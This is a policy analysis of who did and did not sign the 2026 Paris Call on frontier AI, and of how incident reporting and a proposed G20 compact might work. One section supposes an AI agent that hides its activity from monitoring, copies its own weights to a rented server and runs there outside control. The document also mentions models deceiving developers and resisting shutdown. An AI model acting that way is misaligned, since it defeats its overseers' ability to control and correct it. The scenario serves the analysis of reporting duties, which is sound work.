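Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Paris Call, although the United States had declined to and American companies might have preferred to follow their government. Microsoft and OpenAI signed despite having large American government customers and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the administration.

Google has previously backed a French declaration that the United States had not joined. *What Is the 'Paris Call?'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Google and Microsoft supported Macron's Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at its launch. The United States joined only in 2021.

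Zhipu did much the same in 2024, when it signed the Seoul commitments at a summit where the Chinese government did not join the ministers' closing statement. Chinese companies have less freedom to defy their government than American ones, but Beijing evidently tolerated Zhipu signing.

The US government's absence might still have mattered more to some companies than to others. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government, so it has a lot to lose by annoying the administration. Anthropic had clashed with the administration in June and perhaps had less goodwill to protect. These differences could have changed a close decision, but they cannot explain why Google stayed out when Microsoft signed.

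### Objections to the text

The passage on open-weight models, in which developers only acknowledge a risk, is unlikely to have kept companies from signing. Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all signed, and they depend on open weights far more than Google or Amazon does.

Meta and the Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their most important models, so the passage concerns them more. But Meta had already conceded the main point, in stronger terms than the Paris Call uses. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as models became more powerful.

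Only governments make the promise on liability. Liability is a more serious subject for a large company, since a court could order it to pay for damage in many countries at once, but OpenAI has at least as much to fear from such laws as Amazon does. Ten companies signed, although a company might dislike signing a document in which governments announce plans to regulate it.

The developers' promise to be able to shut down a model should not have deterred Google. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might interfere with operators' attempts to change them or shut them down. Google also runs its strongest models on its own servers, as Amazon does. Under the promise, developers that publish weights only need to be able to stop the copies they run themselves.

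Google, Amazon and Meta would also have found little new in the passages on sharing information. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement on exchanging information about threats and dangerous capabilities. SpaceX and the Chinese developers are outside that arrangement, so the Paris text would have changed more for them.

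The most plausible obstacle is the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards, because every signatory makes it and someone else will write the standards. Large companies signed anyway, perhaps because the promise creates no legal duty. A company already in dispute with European regulators might have been more wary of it, and Meta fits this explanation best.

### Had they been asked, and in time?

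The organisers of the Paris meeting seem to have started from the guest list for the June G7 summit at Evian, because Google DeepMind was the only company on Chan's list for the working lunch that did not sign in November. Brookings gives a slightly different list of the companies France invited to Evian: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups. Of the six it names, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce did not sign the Paris Call.

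French officials therefore already had contacts at Google and Meta, and had little reason to leave them out, since a declaration on frontier models looks much better with Google's signature. They probably invited both companies, though no document or official has confirmed it.

Neither Chan nor Brookings names Amazon, SpaceX or any Chinese developer in connection with Evian. That makes it less likely that these developers were invited to Paris, but doesn't rule out an invitation, because neither source names Microsoft or Hugging Face in connection with Evian either, and both companies signed.

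Time may have been short, since Intelligence Online was still describing a meeting of specialists three days before the Call. A company that received the text late would have needed its lawyers, policy staff and research leaders to approve it within days.

Microsoft is as large as Google and still signed, but its president took part in the meeting, so someone with the authority to sign had been following the matter. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia apparently signed without attending, but they are much smaller companies, where one executive can often make such a decision quickly.

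### Google

Slow approval is a more plausible explanation for Google's absence than for the others', because Google was also slow to commit to the EU code. The final version of the code came out on 10 July 2025. OpenAI announced the next day that it intended to sign, and Anthropic did so on 21 July. Google waited until 30 July, three days before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

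The Paris Call had no such deadline, so Google could have kept reading the text after 9 November and still signed. Slow approval therefore becomes a less plausible explanation with each week that Google does not sign.

Google may also have decided that signing was not worth the trouble, since it had already promised more in Seoul and accepted more detailed rules in the EU code. But so had OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed. Their leaders took part in Macron's meeting, where not signing would have been awkward, and the Élysée recorded nobody from Google there. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was simply busy that Monday, that might explain much of the difference.

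There is no sign that Google objects to the Call's content. Hassabis wants the United States to lead on AI rules, but so do the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed.

### Meta

Of the eight, Meta is the most likely to have read the Paris Call and turned it down, because it rejected the EU code. The two texts connect only through the Call's promise to comply with standards that national authorities have recognised. If Meta signed the Call and France or the Netherlands formally recognised the EU code's safety chapter as such a standard, critics could say that Meta had promised to follow a document it had publicly rejected.

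Meta's lawyers would probably have noticed this. They could have argued that the Paris Call is not binding and that no government had yet recognised the code in this way. But Meta had complained about legal uncertainty in the EU code, and the Paris wording is much vaguer.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Meta signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a firmer promise about dangerous models than anything in the Paris Call, so it does not reject all such texts. Second, Kaplan's objections concerned a code with a role in enforcing European law, and Meta may see no contradiction between refusing that code and signing a declaration. If so, it stayed out of the Paris Call for another reason.

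### SpaceX

SpaceX's absence is harder to explain by its past objections. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter of the EU code, which covers roughly the same topics as the Paris Call in more detail. xAI's complaint about copyright does not apply, because the Paris Call's signatories promise nothing on copyright.

SpaceX's relations with France are a more likely cause. In February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X and summoned Musk for questioning, in an investigation that also covers Grok. Prosecutors do not act for the president, but Macron's staff might have hesitated to have Musk sign a call about responsible AI, and Musk might have declined to sign one. Nothing public shows whether France sent an invitation. SpaceX may also have ranked too low to be invited, since three American developers had already agreed to come.

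### Amazon

Amazon's absence is the least explained of any American developer's. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, the full EU code and the elections accord, so a refusal in Paris would have been inconsistent with its record.

Amazon is also a borderline frontier developer. It trains its own Nova models, but it matters more as a cloud company that hosts other developers' models and as a large investor in Anthropic. Organisers who wanted a few famous laboratories and at least one company from every G7 country could easily have overlooked it. Microsoft plays a similar role and did sign, which weakens this argument. However, Microsoft has been unusually active in this kind of diplomacy since at least the 2018 Paris Call. If France did ask Amazon, there is no good explanation for its absence.

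### The Chinese developers

France probably did not invite any of the Chinese developers. Neither they nor their government appears in the record of the meeting. Their absence does not prove that France left them out on purpose, but inviting DeepSeek without telling Beijing would have been strange.

Zhipu's record is the best evidence on whether Chinese companies reject such promises, and it suggests that they do not. The company signed the Seoul commitments, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists its founder, Jie Tang, among the initial signatories. That appeal, from September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits for AI by the end of 2026, which goes well beyond the Paris Call. Henry Papadatos, who signed the Paris Call for SaferAI, is on the same list. However, Tang signed as an individual, and Zhipu may not share his views. Zhipu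 also does not seem to have published the safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, whereas Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, that accepted safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance. The companies promised to test their models for serious dangers and to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do. These commitments overlap considerably with the Paris text. There is less evidence about Moonshot AI.

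Even with an invitation, Chinese developers would have found it harder to sign in 2026 than in 2024. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Signing would have meant joining Anthropic in endorsing the sharing of information about incidents, and either side might have objected.

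## How much do the absences matter?

The absences matter more for the promised incident alerts than for the promised testing methods. A few governments and laboratories can develop a good way of testing models and let others copy it, but an alert system doesn't cover large developers that stay outside it. American and European laws partly make up for this by requiring some of the absent companies to report serious incidents.

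Nobody seems to have publicly argued in detail about what the absences mean for the Paris Call. The published criticism, such as CeSIA's, is mostly about enforcement. But some politicians have leaned toward different answers to the broader question of who has to be included.

Burnham wants the big powers to take part. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the world needed "a single set of global principles and standards" (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

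Canada has been more willing to start with a few partners. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### The case that the absences are serious

A shared repository would mainly help readers compare the leading models on the same risk. They could not use it to compare Google's Gemini with GPT or Claude if Google submitted nothing. Outsiders can test a Gemini model after its release, but they need Google's help to test it earlier or with its safeguards switched off.

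The absences do more harm to alerts between companies, because both the sender and the receiver have to take part. If Microsoft and Mistral AI count as frontier developers, four have signed the Paris Call and eight, including Google and Meta, have not. These twelve companies form 66 possible pairs, and only six of those consist of two signatories, so the Call covers a third of the companies but only 9% of the pairs. A government that passed alerts on would help, but only with incidents it heard about.

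Competition makes this worse. A company that gives outside testers several more weeks delays its release, and a rival that promised nothing can use those weeks to overtake it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for no longer promising to hold back alone.

The American government could require the same of everyone, since most of the leading developers are American. But according to Koopman, Trump told the UN in September that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in".

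### The case for starting small

Safety practices have spread from a few companies before. Anthropic voluntarily published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to write one. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers, including Google and Meta, to publish a safety framework and follow it.

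A testing method that OpenAI and Anthropic used for every release could spread the same way, as customers and lawmakers came to expect it. However, the practice of writing policies has spread more reliably than any particular standard, and Anthropic has since loosened its own policy.

The American government's absence may also matter less for testing than the country's importance suggests. The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If Britain signed, the Paris group includes the better-funded institute.

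Small groups can also move quickly. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible security standards and explore joint evaluations. They will share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Some warnings could therefore reach the American government even though it did not sign the Paris Call.

This depends on the members setting a good example, but Anthropic had already declined to give the British institute early access to its latest model, as Koopman reported in September. British MPs then summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on whether testing before release should become compulsory. Such a law would bind two companies that did not sign the Paris Call, and would do more for outside testing than their signing it would.

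The argument for starting small is convincing for testing methods, since people who had no part in the work can still use a good result, but it is much less convincing for alerts.

### An incident at a company that did not sign

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent escapes its operators' control at a large American developer that did not sign, such as Google or Meta. The agent runs on a model the company already sells in Europe. It hides its activity from the company's monitoring, copies the model's weights to a rented server and keeps working there for two days, without hurting anyone, before staff find it and shut it down.

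The Paris Call does not require the company to tell anyone about the escape. Signing would change little, since signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information. If Microsoft owned the rented server, it might notice the escape and warn others, but it would not break a promise by staying silent. OpenAI and Anthropic might hear about the escape through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Google and Meta.

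The company does have duties under the law:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it cover this incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Unclear, because the agent caused no direct harm |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The same | Five days for a model that copies out its own weights | Yes, if the company signed the safety chapter |
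| California's SB 53 | In force | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably, because the agent deceived its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not yet |
| Paris Call | Not binding | Nobody in particular | None | No |

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether the risk was materially greater.

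The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as serious damage to someone's health or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also covers the theft or self-copying of a model's weights. Google signed the code and Meta did not, so Google would have five days to report such an event, while Meta could argue that it had nothing to report. The EU's rules are also less clear about a model that a company has used only internally.

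If the agent had instead disrupted a hospital's network and injured a patient, its developer would have to report the incident in California and, if the hospital was in Europe, almost certainly to the EU. In Britain, a bill before Parliament would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The hospital's report might arrive before the developer's.

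None of these laws guarantees that the signatories' governments hear about an incident. California may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, and it has no duty to inform France or Canada. France, Finland and the Netherlands might learn something through the EU, while Canada would depend on its partners. A working alert system would fill this gap. It would also help with near misses, which the signatories call "precursor signals" and the laws mostly leave out.

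The gap would be wider if the escape happened at a Chinese developer. The EU rules would apply if the company sold a sufficiently powerful model in Europe. China's own rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, would require the company to report the escape quickly to Chinese regulators if it counted as one. Beijing could then use the channel it agreed on with Washington in September, but the Paris signatories are not part of it.

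The state laws may not last, either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. If a court struck down California's reporting rules, the American government's absence from the Paris Call would matter much more.

### Will the list grow?

Supporters can point to the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron launched in 2018 without the United States. Its membership grew roughly as follows:

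| Date | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2018 | 51 | Over 200 |
| A year later | Over 70 | About 600 |
| After the United States joined, November 2021 | About 80 | About 700 |

The number of states supporting the cyberspace text rose by a little under 60%, mostly in the first year. The same growth would take the 2026 Paris Call from six governments to nine or ten, or from nine to 14. The cyberspace text also launched with much more support, including every member of the European Union. China and Russia have never joined it.

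The American accession is less encouraging than it looks, because it followed a change of president. Trump's first administration stayed out in 2018, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in Paris three years later that the United States would join. France had neither persuaded the Trump administration nor rewritten the text. Trump's current term runs until January 2029, so if the same thing happened again, the United States would join more than two years after the Paris meeting.

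There is little evidence that the 2018 text changed how its supporters behave, but it did produce some useful work. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, led a project on election interference and published a collection of good practices. In 2024 France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process on the trade in commercial hacking tools, which was also a concern of the 2018 text, but they might have done that without it.

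Some evidence suggests that the absences matter little. The supporters promised to work against the spread of malicious software, yet in November 2021 a senior lawmaker of the ruling party in Hungary, a supporter from the start, admitted that the government had bought Pegasus, a program for spying on phones. Outsiders also carried out some of the worst attacks of the period, such as Russia's breach of the software company SolarWinds, which a longer list of supporters would not have prevented.

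The 2018 text therefore gives modest reason to hope that more will sign the 2026 Call, but hardly any to hope that signing will change how they act. The 2026 Call's promises are more specific, so outsiders will at least find it easier to check whether signatories keep them.

### What has happened since 9 November?

Very little has happened under the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada invited new endorsements, but no government or company seems to have announced one since the Dutch list appeared on 10 November. No signatory seems to have named a host for the repository, published a draft of the evaluation framework or set a date for a meeting about either. Less than four weeks had passed by early December, so this is not yet a failure.

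The bigger development came from London. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
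- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three closely resemble the Paris Call's passages on shutdown, disclosure and outside evaluation. Burnham's office did not mention the Paris Call, which slightly weakens the idea that the Call will be the foundation for later agreements. It also means that London has not publicly confirmed Britain's signature.

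The AI Security Institute gave Burnham a new reason for urgency. It warned him in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the institute is right, a signatory list that grows as slowly as the 2018 one will not help in time.

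### Could the Manchester Compact bring in the absentees?

The G20's membership suits the compact because it includes seven of the eight major governments and institutions missing from the Paris Call: the United States, China, Germany, Italy, India, South Korea and the European Union. The eighth, the United Arab Emirates, is not a member. Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone do not have their own seats, so most of the governments on the Dutch list would have less say in the compact than those that stayed out of the Paris Call.

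The G20 works by consensus, which makes agreement difficult. Its members can proceed without one country, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the summit. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States would have the same main weakness as the Paris Call.

The United States would probably set strict terms. In September Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Koopman reported. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI alone contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

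Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just agreed on their incident channel.

The administration's September accord with technology companies suggests that it might accept a text that was voluntary, drew on American companies' practice, and created no oversight body or new liability for those companies. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while its own officials were divided. Those divisions give British diplomats some chance of influencing the American position, but they also mean that an American promise made in spring might not last until autumn.

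China would want something different, including a role for the United Nations and practical help for developing countries. India would probably also ask for wider access to powerful models. Burnham included access in his September proposal, but the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June and may not want to give up the power to do so.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham believes Britain can bridge these differences as an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China. An agreement that satisfied all three would probably be vaguer than the Paris Call, but it might still include something useful, such as a shared definition of a serious incident and a list of offices to call. The United States and China have already accepted the basic idea between themselves.

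Germany, Italy, South Korea and the European Commission should be easier to persuade, since they have shown no objection to the subject and would have a year to prepare. The Commission would mainly need assurance that companies could not use the compact to avoid complying with the AI Act.

Google looks like the easiest company to bring in. On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and planned to call Sam Altman. He has offered all AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which Google could accept without signing the Paris Call.

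Meta and SpaceX will probably follow the Trump administration's position. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both spoke alongside Trump after the White House lunch on 29 September, as did Google's Sundar Pichai, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026). If the administration endorsed a voluntary compact, the two companies would have little reason to refuse it. Without that endorsement, Meta's dislike of European rules and SpaceX's dependence on government contracts would be reasons not to join.

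The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The meeting will be the first real test of American interest in the standards, because the United States, as host, can decide how much time they get.

Japan's plans are much less definite. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that her government aimed to host an AI summit "at an early date", according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, but she gave no date, agenda or guest list. She linked the summit to the "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's long-standing regional strategy, which Beijing regards as an attempt to contain China. A summit tied to that strategy could attract the United States, India and South Korea, but China would be less likely to attend and even less likely to sign anything.

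The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggested that Burnham's timeline could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. The Paris signatories could use the year before the summit to build the alert system and test it among themselves. Joining would then be more useful to the absentees than just adding their names to the call.
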